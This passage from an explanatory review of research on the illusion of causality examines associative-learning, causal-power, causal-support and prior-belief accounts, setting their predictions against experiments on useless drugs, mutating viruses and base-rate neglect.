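The rule's clearest prediction is that an illusion will shrink as people see more patients. Barberia and colleagues tested this with 150 psychology students, half of whom rated the drug after 48 patients and half after 288. Three quarters of the patients took the drug, and 75% recovered whether or not they took it. With the learning rates from Barberia and colleagues' simulations, the drug's average strength should be about 0.2 after 48 patients and almost zero after 288.

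The illusion did not shrink when people saw more patients. The average rating was 55 after 288 patients and almost exactly the same after 48. The researchers calculated that the data were about five times as probable if the extra patients had no effect on the ratings as if they had one.

The students' predictions show that they were still learning after the 48th patient. During the first 48 patients, students predicted recovery for 50% of the untreated cases. In the last 48 of the long version, they predicted it for 73%, close to the true rate. For treated patients, the predictions rose only from 82% to 86%. The students in the long version had therefore learned that people usually recover without the drug, but they still rated it as highly as the other students did. Even if the students had finished learning by the 48th patient, their ratings would contradict the rule, under which finished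 learning should give a rating near zero.

A defender of the rule could also suppose that people learn more slowly than the simulations assume. With learning rates a tenth as large, the drug's average strength would be about 0.34 after 48 patients and 0.30 after 288, and the experiment could easily miss such a small drop. But people who learned that slowly would not so soon expect most treated patients to recover, unless they had expected it from the start. They may have, since people generally assume that medicines work. The usual form of the rule leaves out this prior expectation because it starts every link at zero.

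Some earlier studies did find that illusions fade. In a 2011 study of stereotypes, Murphy and colleagues found that people at first saw an association that was not there but stopped seeing it with more training. Kutzner and colleagues found the same year that a similar illusion persisted even longer. Barberia and colleagues noticed that Murphy's team had asked for judgments every few cases, while Kutzner's had asked only at the end.

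They therefore had their 48-patient group continue to 288 patients, answering the questions again after every 48. By the end, this group's average rating had fallen to 44, compared with 55 among the students who saw as many patients but answered only once. Each time, the students also estimated how many out of 100 new patients would recover with the drug and how many without it. Their estimates for untreated patients rose, while those for treated patients stayed about the same. Barberia and colleagues suggest that the questions drew attention to the comparison between the two groups, which the students might otherwise have neglected. The final rating was still well above zero, however. Describing a good comparison is not enough either. When Barreiro and colleagues told people that the patients had been assigned to treatment at random, the illusion did not diminish.

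Another family of theories fits the training result better. In these theories, people track the four cells, or the two recovery rates, and combine them by a rule that gives some evidence too much weight. Suppose someone compares the recovery rates but counts the untreated rate at three quarters of its value. For the 120-patient table, the result is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, and it would be the same after 12,000 patients. At a recovery rate of 20%, the result would be 0.05, so this rule also produces an outcome-density effect.

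A rule that depends only on the two recovery rates cannot produce a cause-density effect, because treating more patients does not change either rate. Such an effect can arise from a rule that compares the cases that seem to support the drug (A and D) with those that seem to count against it (B and C). In the table, this comparison is 84 cases against 36, which favors the drug even if every case has equal weight. But researchers choose the weights in these rules to fit people's ratings, and nothing in the rules explains why cell A should matter most. The associative view at least offers a reason, since only treated patients who recover directly strengthen the link between the drug and recovery. Causal support, which measures how strongly the data favor a causal link, offers another explanation of the density effects.

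### Outcomes that vary by degree

In most of these experiments a patient either recovers or does not, whereas a real headache may ease a little or a lot. If the illusion depended on sorting patients into four cells, by whether they took the drug and whether they recovered, it might have little to do with ordinary life. Chow, Colagiuri and Livesey (2019), in *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory*, therefore gave each patient an improvement score between 0 and 100, which, as is usual in these experiments, was unrelated to the drug.

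In their first experiment, 112 people each saw 100 patients. Some saw improvements of exactly 20 or 80, and others saw improvements scattered around those two numbers. Whether the improvements were fixed or scattered, people rated the drug more highly when large improvements were common. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating was 4.7 when 80% of the improvements were large and 3.1 when 20% were.

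The second experiment used the whole range of improvements, including middling ones that were hard to call successes or failures. People rated the drug from −100 (it makes recovery worse) to +100 (it makes recovery better), so they could err in either direction. The average rating was 33.6 when most improvements were large and 16.5 when most were small. The illusion therefore does not require clear-cut outcomes or a scale that allows only positive errors.

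The Rescorla–Wagner rule can handle these outcomes because λ can stand for the amount of improvement instead of being 0 or 1. But another of Chow and colleagues' results is harder for the rule to explain. Before seeing each outcome, participants predicted how much the patient would improve. They predicted more improvement with the drug than without it, by about five points in the second experiment, but the gap was not reliably larger when large improvements were common. According to the rule, this gap is the drug's associative strength, so anything that raises the ratings by raising that strength should also widen the gap.

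Together with Barberia and colleagues' experiment, in which students learned to predict recovery without the drug but kept rating it highly, this suggests that causal ratings depend on more than what people have learned to predict. People may still base much of their rating on associative learning, but something else must affect how they use what they learned, such as the weight they give to different cases or how they interpret the question.

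### Who is most prone to the illusion?

If illusions come from unfinished learning, people who stop gathering evidence early should have stronger ones. Moreno-Fernández, Blanco and Matute (2021) tested this in *The tendency to stop collecting information is linked to illusions of causality*, with a task that psychologists often use to study delusions. A box contains either 60 red beads and 40 blue ones or the reverse. Participants draw beads one at a time, putting each one back, and stop when they feel ready to say which mix the box holds. Deciding after two or three beads counts as jumping to conclusions.

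Among 100 adults recruited online, those who drew fewer beads gave a useless drug higher ratings (r = −0.28). Among 61 students, the correlation was −0.33. Participants could choose how many patients to see before rating the drug, so the researchers could check whether hasty people had stronger illusions because they saw fewer patients. The number of patients did not explain the link in either study.

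This is further evidence against the idea that the illusion is just unfinished learning, but it is weaker than the evidence from the training experiment. Nearly all the online participants stopped after 9 or 18 patients, and nobody saw more than 27. In the worked example above, the drug's average strength is 0.46 after 9 patients and 0.41 after 27, so the rule predicts little difference over that range. Moreno-Fernández and colleagues suggest that hasty people may instead give too much weight to cases that match their expectations.

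Ratings in the contingency task are also related to beliefs outside the laboratory. *Proneness to false memory generation predicts pseudoscientific belief endorsement* cites work by Torres and colleagues in which people with stronger illusions believed more in pseudoscience. Saltor and colleagues (2023), in *Thinking disposition, thinking style, and susceptibility to causal illusion*, found that people with weaker illusions were better at telling fake news about COVID-19 from real news. *The contingency illusion bias as a potential driver of science denial* reports that several tasks of this kind measure a common tendency, and that people with more of it are more likely to reject science, even after controlling for their politics. These findings are all correlational, so the illusions could contribute to the beliefs, or a general habit of accepting the first explanation that comes to mind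 could produce both.

Blanco and colleagues looked for such a habit in their two 2026 studies. They preregistered both, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. They gave participants a questionnaire about four thinking styles. Actively open-minded thinkers look for evidence against their own beliefs, while close-minded thinkers tend to be dogmatic. The other two styles are a preference for intuition and a preference for effortful thinking.

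In the first study, where participants chose whom to treat, none of the four styles was reliably related to the illusion. But 87 participants had treated everyone, so even the careful thinkers among them had no evidence about untreated patients. When Blanco and colleagues left these participants out, people who were more open-minded had weaker illusions (a correlation of −0.34), and those who were more close-minded or intuitive had stronger ones (0.31 and 0.32). They had not planned this analysis, so they ran a second study with 200 new participants. This time everyone saw the same 40 patients, half treated and half untreated, and 80% of each group recovered.

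The average rating was 51, and the same three relationships appeared but were weaker, with correlations of −0.18 for open-mindedness, 0.14 for close-mindedness and 0.18 for a preference for intuition. A preference for effortful thinking made no detectable difference, perhaps because thinking hard about the wrong cases does not help. Blanco and colleagues conclude that the illusion comes from quick, intuitive processing. But correlations this small leave most of the variation between people unexplained, and giving cell A too much weight could be just as quick and intuitive as forming an association.

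## The view that causal readings are reasonable inferences from limited data

Patricia Cheng, Thomas Griffiths, Joshua Tenenbaum and other psychologists start with the problem the reasoner has to solve, whereas the associative view starts with a learning process and works out which judgments it would produce. For example, a doctor with a few dozen records can see who took a drug and who recovered, but not which recoveries the drug produced. These researchers work out what a sensible person would conclude from the records, then check whether people conclude the same. If they do, ratings that look wrong when compared with ΔP may be good answers to a different question.

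### Causal power

ΔP measures how much more often an outcome occurs when the candidate cause is present than when it is absent. Cheng (1997), in *From Covariation to Causation*, argues that people want to know how strongly the cause acts, which can be quite different from ΔP. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Structure and strength in causal induction*, illustrate this with two chemicals that may each switch on a gene in mice. For each chemical, researchers inject 60 mice and leave another 60 uninjected.

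| | Gene active in uninjected mice | Gene active in injected mice | ΔP | Causal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical 1 | 30 of 60 | 36 of 60 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Chemical 2 | 54 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 0.1 | 1 |

ΔP is the same for both chemicals, but their causal power differs. Causal power is the estimated probability that a cause produces the outcome in a case where nothing else would have. If the injected mice started out like the uninjected ones, about 30 of those that received chemical 1 would have had an inactive gene without it. The chemical switched the gene on in 6 of them, so its causal power is 6/30. About 6 of the mice that received chemical 2 would have had an inactive gene without it, and it switched the gene on in all 6, so its causal power is 6/6.

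Cheng derived a general formula from the assumption that causes act independently. Let b be the probability that the background, meaning all the other causes together, produces the outcome. Let w be the probability that the candidate cause produces it when present. With the candidate present, the outcome occurs if either of them produces it. Adding b and w counts the cases where both would have produced it twice, so the formula subtracts those once:

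P(outcome | cause) = b + w − bw

P(outcome | no cause) = b

ΔP = w − bw = w(1 − b)

w = ΔP / (1 − b) = ΔP / (1 − P(outcome | no cause))

The denominator is the share of cases in which the candidate cause could make a difference. A preventive cause can do so only where the outcome would otherwise have occurred, so its power is −ΔP / P(outcome | no cause).

The formula also shows when an experiment cannot give an answer. Cheng once had an allergy test in which the doctor scratched a grid on her back and put a different food on each scratch, and hives came up at every spot. She turned out to be allergic to scratches as well as to some food, so the hives would have come up without any food. ΔP was zero for every food, but the doctor could not conclude that the foods were harmless. In the formula, the denominator is zero, so the power is undefined. According to Cheng, people in experiments say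 they are uncertain about such cases when given that option, and otherwise give a rating about halfway between "cause" and "not a cause."

ΔP is sometimes more useful than causal power. Someone deciding whether to pay for a pill, without knowing whether he would recover anyway, needs to know how much the pill raises his chance of recovery, which is ΔP if the other causes are constant. Ambuehl and colleagues therefore consider it an open question whether people reason with causal power when they make real decisions or only when they answer survey questions about it.

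### When other causes vary with the candidate

The derivation uses the same b for cases with and without the candidate cause. If the background is more active when the candidate is present, the formula credits the candidate with work that other causes did. Writing b₁ for the background's probability of producing the outcome when the candidate is present, and b₀ for its probability when the candidate is absent, the contingency becomes

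ΔP = w(1 − b₁) + (b₁ − b₀)

The second term does not reflect any effect of the candidate. In the town where hot weather raises both ice cream sales and crime, the sales have no effect on crime, so w is zero and the second term makes up the whole ΔP of 0.24. The simpler formula would still give the sales a causal power of 0.24/0.72, or one third. Random assignment prevents this error by making b₁ and b₀ equal, apart from chance.

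Cheng expected people to understand this without training. In her example, someone notices that breast-feeding mothers are absent-minded more often than other mothers of infants, but also knows that they lose more sleep, and so hesitates to blame breast-feeding. The example is imperfect, because if they lose sleep to night feeds, breast-feeding does make them absent-minded indirectly. Cheng argued that when people do accept a spurious cause, they wrongly believe that the other causes are constant.

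This view would also explain many of the errors in the vignette experiments. A reader who cannot think of any other difference between students with high and low self-esteem would be reasoning soundly from a false premise. But almost any mistaken causal judgment can be excused this way unless researchers also find out what the person assumed about other causes.

### Causal support

Causal power measures how strong an effect is, but the effect may not exist. Six extra mice out of 60 could easily be due to chance. Griffiths and Tenenbaum therefore separate the strength of a causal link from its existence, and propose that people who rate a cause are often judging whether there is a link at all.

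Their measure compares two models. In the model without a link, only the background can produce the outcome, with an unknown probability b. In the model with a link, the candidate can produce it too, with an unknown power w, and the two combine as in Cheng's derivation. Causal support is the logarithm of a ratio:

causal support = log [ P(data | link) / P(data | no link) ]

Causal support is positive when the data favor a link and negative when they favor no link. Because b and w are unknown, Griffiths and Tenenbaum average each probability over all their possible values. They use uniform priors, which treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the data arrive.

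Two null contingencies show how this works. In each, there are eight cases with the candidate cause and eight without it.

Suppose the outcome occurs in all 16 cases. Without a link, the probability of this is b¹⁶, which averages 1/17, or about 0.059. With a link, the probability is b⁸ for the eight cases without the candidate, multiplied by (b + w − bw)⁸ for the eight cases with it. This averages about 0.080. The data therefore favor a link by about 1.36 to 1 (0.080/0.059), which is hardly any evidence either way. They favor a link slightly because b might be below 1. In that case, the eight outcomes without the candidate were due to luck, and a link would help to explain the other eight.

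Now suppose the outcome never occurs. Without a link, the probability of this is (1 − b)¹⁶, which again averages 1/17. With a link, the candidate must also have failed to produce the outcome in all eight cases where it was present, so the probability is (1 − b)¹⁶ × (1 − w)⁸. The extra factor averages 1/9, so the data are nine times as probable without a link as with one.

ΔP is zero both times, but the candidate had eight chances to show an effect in the second case and none in the first. The more common the outcome is without the candidate, the fewer chances a real cause has to produce a visible effect, and the less a ΔP of zero counts against it. Someone judging whether a drug does anything should therefore be less sure that a useless drug is useless when most patients recover. This outcome-density effect arises because the evidence against the drug gets weaker, but the data still count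 against the drug unless nearly everyone recovers.

Causal support can be calculated even when there are no untreated patients, whereas ΔP cannot. Griffiths and Tenenbaum imagine a doctor whose only patient with a rare disease recovered after treatment. With uniform priors, that recovery favors a link by 1.5 to 1. Three recoveries out of three raise the ratio to about 2 to 1, and twenty out of twenty to 3.6 to 1. If the doctor then reports that twenty untreated patients all stayed ill, the ratio exceeds ten billion to one. When Griffiths and Tenenbaum gave 20 people these results on cards, along with a card showing no patients, 15 put the cards in exactly this order. On this account, a person whose headache went away after a pill has some evidence that it worked, though very little.

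However, causal support compares only a causal link with no link, and leaves out the possibility of a common cause. With the ice cream figures, it favors an effect of ice cream on crime by nearly 100 to 1, and more days of data would make the ratio larger. Causal support can therefore show that a person has good reason to believe in an association, but it helps justify inferring a cause only if something else has already ruled out the alternatives.

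### Tests against people's ratings

Marc Buehner and Cheng ran the best-known test of causal power in 1997. Buehner, Cheng and Clifford report it in full in *From Covariation to Causation*, a 2003 paper with the same main title as Cheng's. In one part, 52 students rated how strongly each of 15 kinds of rays caused viruses to mutate, on a scale from 0 to 100. Before each rating, they saw 16 dishes one at a time, eight exposed to the rays and eight not.

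Some of the results contradicted ΔP. With ΔP held at 0.25, the average rating rose from 34 to 58 as the mutation rate without rays rose from zero to 75%. Causal power rises from 0.25 to 1 over that range. When 57 other students judged vaccines that might prevent a disease, ratings fell as the disease rate without the vaccine rose, as the formula for preventive power predicts. The Rescorla–Wagner rule can produce both trends only if its learning rates change from one task to the other.

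Other results contradicted causal power. In four conditions every exposed dish mutated, which makes the power 1, but the average rating fell from 89 to 58 as ΔP fell from 1 to 0.25. Ratings also varied with the mutation rate for rays that made no difference, where ΔP is zero and causal power is either zero or, if every dish mutated, undefined. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Theory-Based Causal Induction*, treat these ratings as estimates of the probability that a link exists. The table compares the ratings with that probability, calculated with uniform priors and even prior odds of a link.

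| Dishes that mutated, with and without rays | What the data favor | Probability of a link | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | A link, by 1.4 to 1 | 58% | 41 |
| 6 of 8 | No link, by 1.4 to 1 | 42% | 43 |
| 4 of 8 | No link, by 2 to 1 | 33% | 37 |
| 2 of 8 | No link, by 3 to 1 | 24% | 29 |
| 0 of 8 | No link, by 9 to 1 | 10% | 9 |

Apart from the top row, the match is very close. But the students rated how strongly the rays caused mutation, and the comparison assumes they were judging whether the rays caused it at all.

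In 2000, Klaus Lober and David Shanks, who favor the associative view, tested causal power by holding it constant while varying ΔP, and the reverse. In their experiments with summarized data, people's ratings had a correlation of 0.98 with ΔP and 0.58 with causal power. But the ratings for three conditions, all with a ΔP of 0.4, fitted neither measure. In the first condition, the outcome occurred in 30 of 30 cases with the candidate cause and 18 of 30 without it. The counts were 24 and 12 in the second condition, and 12 and 0 in the third. ΔP predicts equal ratings for all three, while causal power predicts a steady fall, from 1 to 0.67 to 0.4. People rated the second condition lowest.

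Lober and Shanks thought this dip deserved little weight. Causal support predicts it, because the middle condition's difference between 24 and 12 could more easily arise by chance than one between 12 and none, and its power is lower than in the condition with 30 and 18. Griffiths and Tenenbaum looked for the dip again with 108 students and larger samples. They found it when ΔP was 0.4 or 0.07, but not when it was 0.02. The dip did not appear when Lober and Shanks presented cases one at a time, perhaps because participants in that procedure gave ratings after small blocks of cases.

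Causal support correlated with people's ratings more closely than either rival measure did, at 0.97 in Buehner and Cheng's experiment and 0.99 in Lober and Shanks's. But ΔP did almost as well in Lober and Shanks's experiment, and in Griffiths and Tenenbaum's own experiment an ordinary statistical test of association did slightly better than causal support (0.965 against 0.952). The evidence that people take account of uncertainty is therefore stronger than the evidence that they use causal support.

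Buehner and colleagues suspected that many of the deviations from causal power came from an ambiguous question, so they gave 51 students a clearer one. The students saw all 72 patients in a study at once, as smiling or frowning faces, and learned that the company had assigned patients to the medicine at random. They said whether the medicine caused headaches, prevented them or did neither. When they said it caused headaches, they estimated how many of 100 people without headaches would get one after taking it. In all ten conditions, the median answer equaled the causal power. Of the 50 students who judged both useless medicines, 47 said neither had any effect.

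The illusion partly returned when another 31 students answered the same question after seeing 24 patients one at a time. Only 20 said both useless medicines had no effect. In a final experiment with 16 students, Buehner and colleagues also asked whether headaches had been more common with the medicine, less common or equally common. Nine students reported a difference for at least one useless medicine, and their causal judgments matched the differences they reported. The seven who reported no difference gave no causal ratings. Buehner and colleagues conclude that the students reasoned correctly from frequencies they had misperceived.

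That conclusion needs some caution because the students answered the question about frequencies after rating the medicine, so they may have adjusted their answers to agree with the rating. In the original experiment with rays, students estimated that mutation was on average only about four percentage points more common with useless rays than without them, yet their ratings of those rays averaged 32. Errors in both directions may partly cancel out in the four-point average, but it is small for ratings that high. Even if misperception fully explained the ratings, people would still be making a mistake in how they count or remember cases, though not in how they draw inferences from them.

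### What people expect of causes

People may expect some kinds of cause more than others, so uniform priors, though convenient, may not match their assumptions. In *Modeling Causal Learning Using Bayesian Generic Priors on Generative and Preventive Powers*, Lu, Yuille and colleagues (2006) proposed that people favor causes that are both necessary and sufficient, so that the outcome nearly always occurs with the cause and hardly ever without it. They built this preference into causal support by giving extra weight to the possibility that the candidate cause produces nearly all occurrences of the outcome and to the possibility that background causes do.

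In Lu and colleagues' first experiment, students judged how likely it was that a medicine caused or relieved headaches. Predictions with the new priors correlated with the ratings at 0.94, compared with 0.71 for uniform priors. The researchers had chosen the strength of the preference in the new priors to fit these ratings, but they kept it fixed for two further experiments, where the advantage over uniform priors was even larger. The difference was most striking when the data looked as if a single strong cause had produced them. After seeing data on only 16 patients, students were on average 85% confident that a link existed, while uniform priors predicted less than 50%.

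Lu and colleagues developed the idea in 2008 as a preference for few, strong causes. Yeung and Griffiths tested it in 2015 with iterated learning, a method in which each answer determines the data for the next round. After enough rounds, the answers should reflect people's prior expectations more than the original data. Ambuehl and colleagues report that the results confirmed a preference for causes that nearly always work. But people did not expect background causes to be weak when the candidate cause was strong, so the results did not support the preference for few causes.

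These priors explain why people jump to conclusions from a few striking cases, but they explain the causal illusion less well. Suppose that 75% of untreated patients recover, and that someone expects any effective drug to cure 90% of the patients who would not have recovered without it. If the drug is effective, 97.5% of treated patients should then recover. When only 75% do, this person has much stronger evidence that the drug is useless than someone who thought it might have a weak effect.

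### Groups of unequal size

Causal support also poorly predicts the effect of cause density. People in Shankar and colleagues' experiment rated a useless drug more highly when 80% of patients took it than when 20% did. With uniform priors, the data favor the absence of a link by about 2.6 to 1 at 80% and 2.3 to 1 at 20%, so the ratings should, if anything, have been slightly lower at 80%.

A stronger Bayesian argument concerns illusory correlation, the psychologists' term for seeing an association where there is none. Ambuehl and colleagues cite Costello and Watts (2019) and Gershman and Cikara (2023) as showing that it can result from sensible updating. A careful reasoner combines what he observes about a group with what he expected beforehand, and gives the observations more weight when the group is larger. If two groups have the same recovery rate but one is larger, he will therefore estimate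 different rates for them.

In the earlier table of 120 patients, 80 of 100 recovered with the drug and 16 of 20 without it. If the reasoner's expectations carry the weight of ten earlier patients, five of whom recovered, he estimates a recovery rate of 77% (85/110) with the drug and 70% (21/30) without it, so the drug seems to help by seven percentage points. The same arithmetic applies to stereotypes. If 20 of 100 people from a majority and 4 of 20 from a minority have committed crimes, his estimates are 23% and 30%, and the minority seems more criminal. In both examples, the estimates differ because the reasoner is cautious and relies more on his prior expectations for the group he knows less about.

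This explanation depends on what people expected. In Shankar and colleagues' comparison, half of the patients recovered, so the explanation works there only if people had expected fewer than half to recover. It also cannot explain illusions when the groups are equally large, because caution then affects both estimates equally. Barreiro and colleagues' participants saw groups of equal size and still rated a useless drug above 50.

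### The cost of missing a cause

Some defenders of quick causal judgments argue that some errors are worse than others. If a berry is poisonous, someone who misses the connection may die, while someone who wrongly suspects a harmless berry only misses out on some food. Suppose that missing a real danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Then it is better to avoid the berry whenever the probability that it is poisonous exceeds 1 in 21, or just under 5%. Even if eight people had eaten it and eight had not, and nobody had fallen ill, the probability of a link would still be 10%, given even odds beforehand, so avoiding the berry would still be the better choice.

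Lu and colleagues briefly suggest that being quick to draw causal conclusions may help animals survive, as long as later experience can correct the mistaken ones. For instance, rats often begin by fearing a new signal that comes before a shock, even when the two are unrelated.

The argument justifies avoiding the berry, but not believing that it is probably poisonous. A person can take precautions against something he thinks unlikely, and experimenters ask participants how well a drug works, not whether they would take it just in case. Mistakenly inferring a cause can also do harm, as when a patient takes a useless remedy instead of one that works.

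### More cases should weaken the illusion

All these defenses depend on limited data, and most weaken as data accumulate. In the example of 120 patients, the apparent seven-point benefit shrinks to about one point with ten times as many patients and the same recovery rates. The defense based on causal support also weakens, except when the outcome always occurs. In that case the data never favor a link by more than about 1.4 to 1, but they never count against it either. If the outcome sometimes fails to occur without the candidate cause, the evidence for no link grows with the number of cases. It grows fastest when the outcome never occurs, from 9 to 1 with eight cases in each group to 51 to 1 with fifty.

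People can recognize that a null result from a small sample is weaker evidence against a causal link than one from a large sample. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 20 people to rank studies by how likely it was that a chemical switched on a gene, and 16 of them ranked the null results correctly. They considered a link least likely when none of 50 injected and 50 uninjected mice had an active gene, and most likely when the same result came from only four mice in each group.

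But Barberia and colleagues' students, who saw their patients one at a time, rated a useless drug at about 55 after both 48 and 288 patients. With uniform priors, the data they saw favor no link by about 1.8 to 1 after 48 patients and 3.7 to 1 after 288. The evidence grows slowly because most patients recover anyway, so the unchanged ratings are a weaker objection to this view than they first appear, but the additional patients should still have made a visible difference to the ratings.

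Suppose the students were rating the probability of a link and began with a strong belief that medicines work. To arrive at 55% after 48 patients, they would have needed to start at about 68%. From that starting point, they should have fallen to about 37% after 288 patients. A stronger initial belief would explain the rating after 288 patients but would predict a rating above 55% after 48. Supposing that they were rating the strength of the effect doesn't help either, because more patients also make it less likely that chance has hidden a sizable effect.

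Misperceived frequencies can explain only part of this result. The students kept expecting more recoveries with the drug than without it, but the difference they expected shrank as they saw more patients, so ratings based on it should have fallen too. Poor memory might explain the result better, since someone who remembers only the last few dozen patients never accumulates the evidence of all 288. But forgetting alone would not explain why the students who answered the questions after every 48 patients lowered their ratings.

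Griffiths and Tenenbaum acknowledge in their 2009 paper that their framework is "not strictly normative." Someone with the wrong general theory of how causes work can reason correctly from it and still be wrong after extensive experience. For example, someone who believes that untreated patients had some hidden advantage could keep believing in a useless drug after any number of null results. But Griffiths and Tenenbaum calculate causal support on the assumption that the background acts equally on both groups. On that assumption, the students who saw 288 patients should have thought less of the drug.

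## The view that prior beliefs and plausible mechanisms supply the cause

People in the restaurant study were much readier to conclude that self-esteem improves grades than the reverse. Neither associative learning nor causal support explains that preference. The simplest explanation is that many of them already believed confidence helps students do well. Some psychologists think people usually reach causal conclusions this way. In their view, people already have a causal explanation in mind, and the association then seems to confirm it.

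Expectations can even make people see an association that isn't there. *Previous knowledge can induce an illusion of causality through actively biasing behavior* describes how Chapman and Chapman paired signs from diagnostic tests with symptoms at random. People who judged the pairs tended to see the correlations they had expected.

On this view, people's beliefs about how things work determine which evidence they look for and how much attention they give it. This is a stronger claim than that of Bayesian accounts of causal judgment, which also include prior beliefs, but as starting probabilities that the data then revise.

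### Causal schemas

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued in 1980 that people interpret evidence through causal schemas, familiar patterns of cause and effect. If so, people should reason more confidently from a cause to its effect than from an effect to its cause. In one problem, they asked people which is more probable: that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does, or that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. People could also answer that the two are equally probable.

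The daughter of a blue-eyed mother is as likely to have blue eyes as the mother of a blue-eyed daughter, as long as blue eyes are equally common in both generations. Suppose 30 of 100 mothers have blue eyes, 30 of their 100 daughters do, and in 20 pairs both do. Then 20 of the 30 blue-eyed mothers have a blue-eyed daughter, and 20 of the 30 blue-eyed daughters have a blue-eyed mother. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Causal and diagnostic reasoning*, 75 of 165 people said the two were equally likely. Another 69 thought the inference from mother to daughter, which runs from cause to effect, was more probable, and only 21 chose the reverse.

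Later studies found less of an asymmetry. Burns and Pearl (1980), in *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments*, asked 107 engineering students about themselves and their families, including whether they and their mothers had blue eyes. Then 58 graduate students estimated the proportions in both directions, with about equal accuracy.

In *Causal Asymmetry in Inductive Judgments*, Fernbach and Darlow (2009) asked 180 people to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely an effect was given its cause, or a cause given its effect. In some items, the effect could easily have had another cause. For example, a newborn may have dark skin because of its father, whereas a drug-addicted newborn almost certainly has a drug-addicted mother.

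| Average rating | Other causes strong | Other causes weak |
|---|---|---|
| From cause to effect | 75 | 70 |
| From effect to cause | 59 | 82 |

People did not favor the causal direction overall. When they reasoned backward from the effect, they allowed for other causes, and their ratings matched those implied by their own estimates of the separate probabilities. They largely ignored other causes when they reasoned forward from the cause. For example, when asked about the baby of a dark-skinned mother, they seem to have thought about what the mother passes on and forgotten the father. Their forward ratings averaged 72, although their own estimates implied 81.

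Causal schemas may also affect which statistics people use. *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) describes a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness who identifies colors correctly 80% of the time says the cab was Blue. If cabs of both colors are equally likely to be in an accident, then in 100 such accidents the witness would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Blue cabs and mistake 17 of the 85 Green ones for Blue. The cab is therefore Blue in 12 of the 29 cases when he reports Blue, or 41%. The median estimate of the probability that the cab was Blue was 80%, as if the number of cabs of each color did not matter.

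In a second version, the two companies are the same size, but Green cabs have 85% of the accidents. The median answer fell to 60%, although the correct answer is still 41%. Tversky and Kahneman argue that it fell because the accident figure suggests a cause, that Green drivers are reckless, whereas the number of cabs on the road does not.

In a 1977 experiment, Icek Ajzen asked participants to judge how likely it was that a particular student had passed an exam. Some read that 75% of the class had passed, and others that 75% had failed, which suggests an easy or a hard exam. Their average estimates differed by 34 percentage points. Other participants read that a psychologist had deliberately picked a sample in which 75% had passed or 75% had failed, which is no evidence of how hard the exam was. Those estimates differed by only 12 points, although the sample's pass rate should matter about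 as much as the class's if the student came from the sample.

The cab result has not held up as well. Sloman (2003), in *Causal Models can be Used to Predict Base-Rate Neglect*, gave the two versions to 337 people online, and the median answer was 75% for both. But answers did depend on what people thought was relevant. Among those who answered the cab question first, people who considered only the witness relevant gave a median of 80%, while those who also considered the two companies' figures relevant gave medians of 46% and 50% in the two versions. Sloman had asked whether a change in those figures would change their belief about the cab, and he acknowledges that people may have said yes because they saw a statistical connection, without thinking of it as a cause.

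### Mechanisms and the weight of evidence

In a 1995 study, Woo-kyoung Ahn and colleagues described events such as a traffic accident and let people ask questions about the cause. People mostly asked about possible mechanisms, such as whether the driver had been drinking. They seldom asked for comparisons that would reveal an association, such as whether other drivers had accidents on the same road.

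This shows what people ask about, but not where their knowledge came from. Someone asks whether a driver had been drinking because he already knows that drunk drivers crash more often, and he or somebody else must have learned that from cases. People who prefer mechanisms may therefore be using old evidence about associations instead of collecting new evidence.

Theorists disagree about how far such knowledge takes priority over new data. Harold Kelley thought that people use the data properly and fall back on their causal knowledge when the data are weak. Peter White proposed that people consider the data only if they already find the causal relationship plausible. Jonathan Fugelsang and Valerie Thompson tested this by giving people scenarios in which the candidate cause was either plausible or implausible, and varying how strongly it was associated with the outcome. *Previous knowledge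 can induce an illusion of causality through actively biasing behavior* reports that both plausibility and the strength of the association affected people's judgments, but that the strength of the association had less influence when the cause was implausible.

Their result goes against the strict form of White's proposal if people still gave the data some weight in implausible scenarios. It also isn't clear evidence of bias, because people with different prior beliefs can reason correctly and still respond differently to the same data. Suppose the data are 10 times as likely if a causal link exists as if it doesn't. Someone who began by thinking the link 50% likely should raise that estimate to 91%, a rise of 41 percentage points. Someone who began at 1% should reach only 9%, a rise of 8 points.

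Bes, Sloman and colleagues (2012), in *Non-Bayesian Inference*, report results that are harder to reconcile with sensible updating. They gave people all the statistics they needed and varied only the causal explanation. In the first of three experiments, 144 students at the University of Toulouse read about sets of three related variables, such as sleep quality, magnesium level and muscle tone. All three were high in 40% of people and low in another 40%, and the remaining 20% had a mix of high and low. The students then read that researchers had found an explanation. In one version, magnesium improved both sleep and muscle tone. In others, the explanation was a causal chain that started with one of the two variables the students would judge and ended with the other. Another version gave no explanation.

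Finally, the students read that Mary sleeps well and estimated the probability that she has good muscle tone. If the mixed cases are spread evenly, 50 of every 100 people sleep well and about 43 of those also have good muscle tone, so the answer is about 87% whatever the explanation. The students' estimates were lowest when the explanation was that sleep and muscle tone shared a common cause, and highest when it was that sleeping well causes good muscle tone. With no explanation, the average estimate was 52%.

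The difference between the chains and the common cause was about half a standard deviation. It was smaller in a second experiment with 180 students, and about half a standard deviation again in a third with 120, who saw individual cases instead of percentages. Half of those 120 students saw 5 cases and half saw 60. The number of cases made no detectable difference, even though the explanation should have mattered much less with 60.

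Bes and colleagues show mathematically that a Bayesian account fails even if the students combined the statistics with expectations about how strong each link was, provided that causes make their effects more likely and that people expect links of similar strength in every version. The estimate for a common cause should then fall between the estimates for the two directions of a chain, but the students put it below both. Bes and colleagues suggest that a chain is easier to imagine as a single mechanism, whereas a common cause requires two.

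These experiments show that a causal story can change how strong an association seems. They do not show anyone mistaking a correlation for a cause, because the students estimated probabilities rather than judging causes. In the first experiment, 57 of the 144 students gave similar estimates for all three causal structures, so the story did not affect everyone. Estimates were generally well below what the statistics justified, so many students may have found the statistics hard to use and turned to the explanation instead.

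*Causal Beliefs and Empirical Evidence* reports two experiments in which people looked up information about pairs of patients to make a medical diagnosis. Strong causal beliefs could lead them to neglect relevant evidence, but training with the evidence beforehand could weaken this effect.

### Why one explanation seems enough

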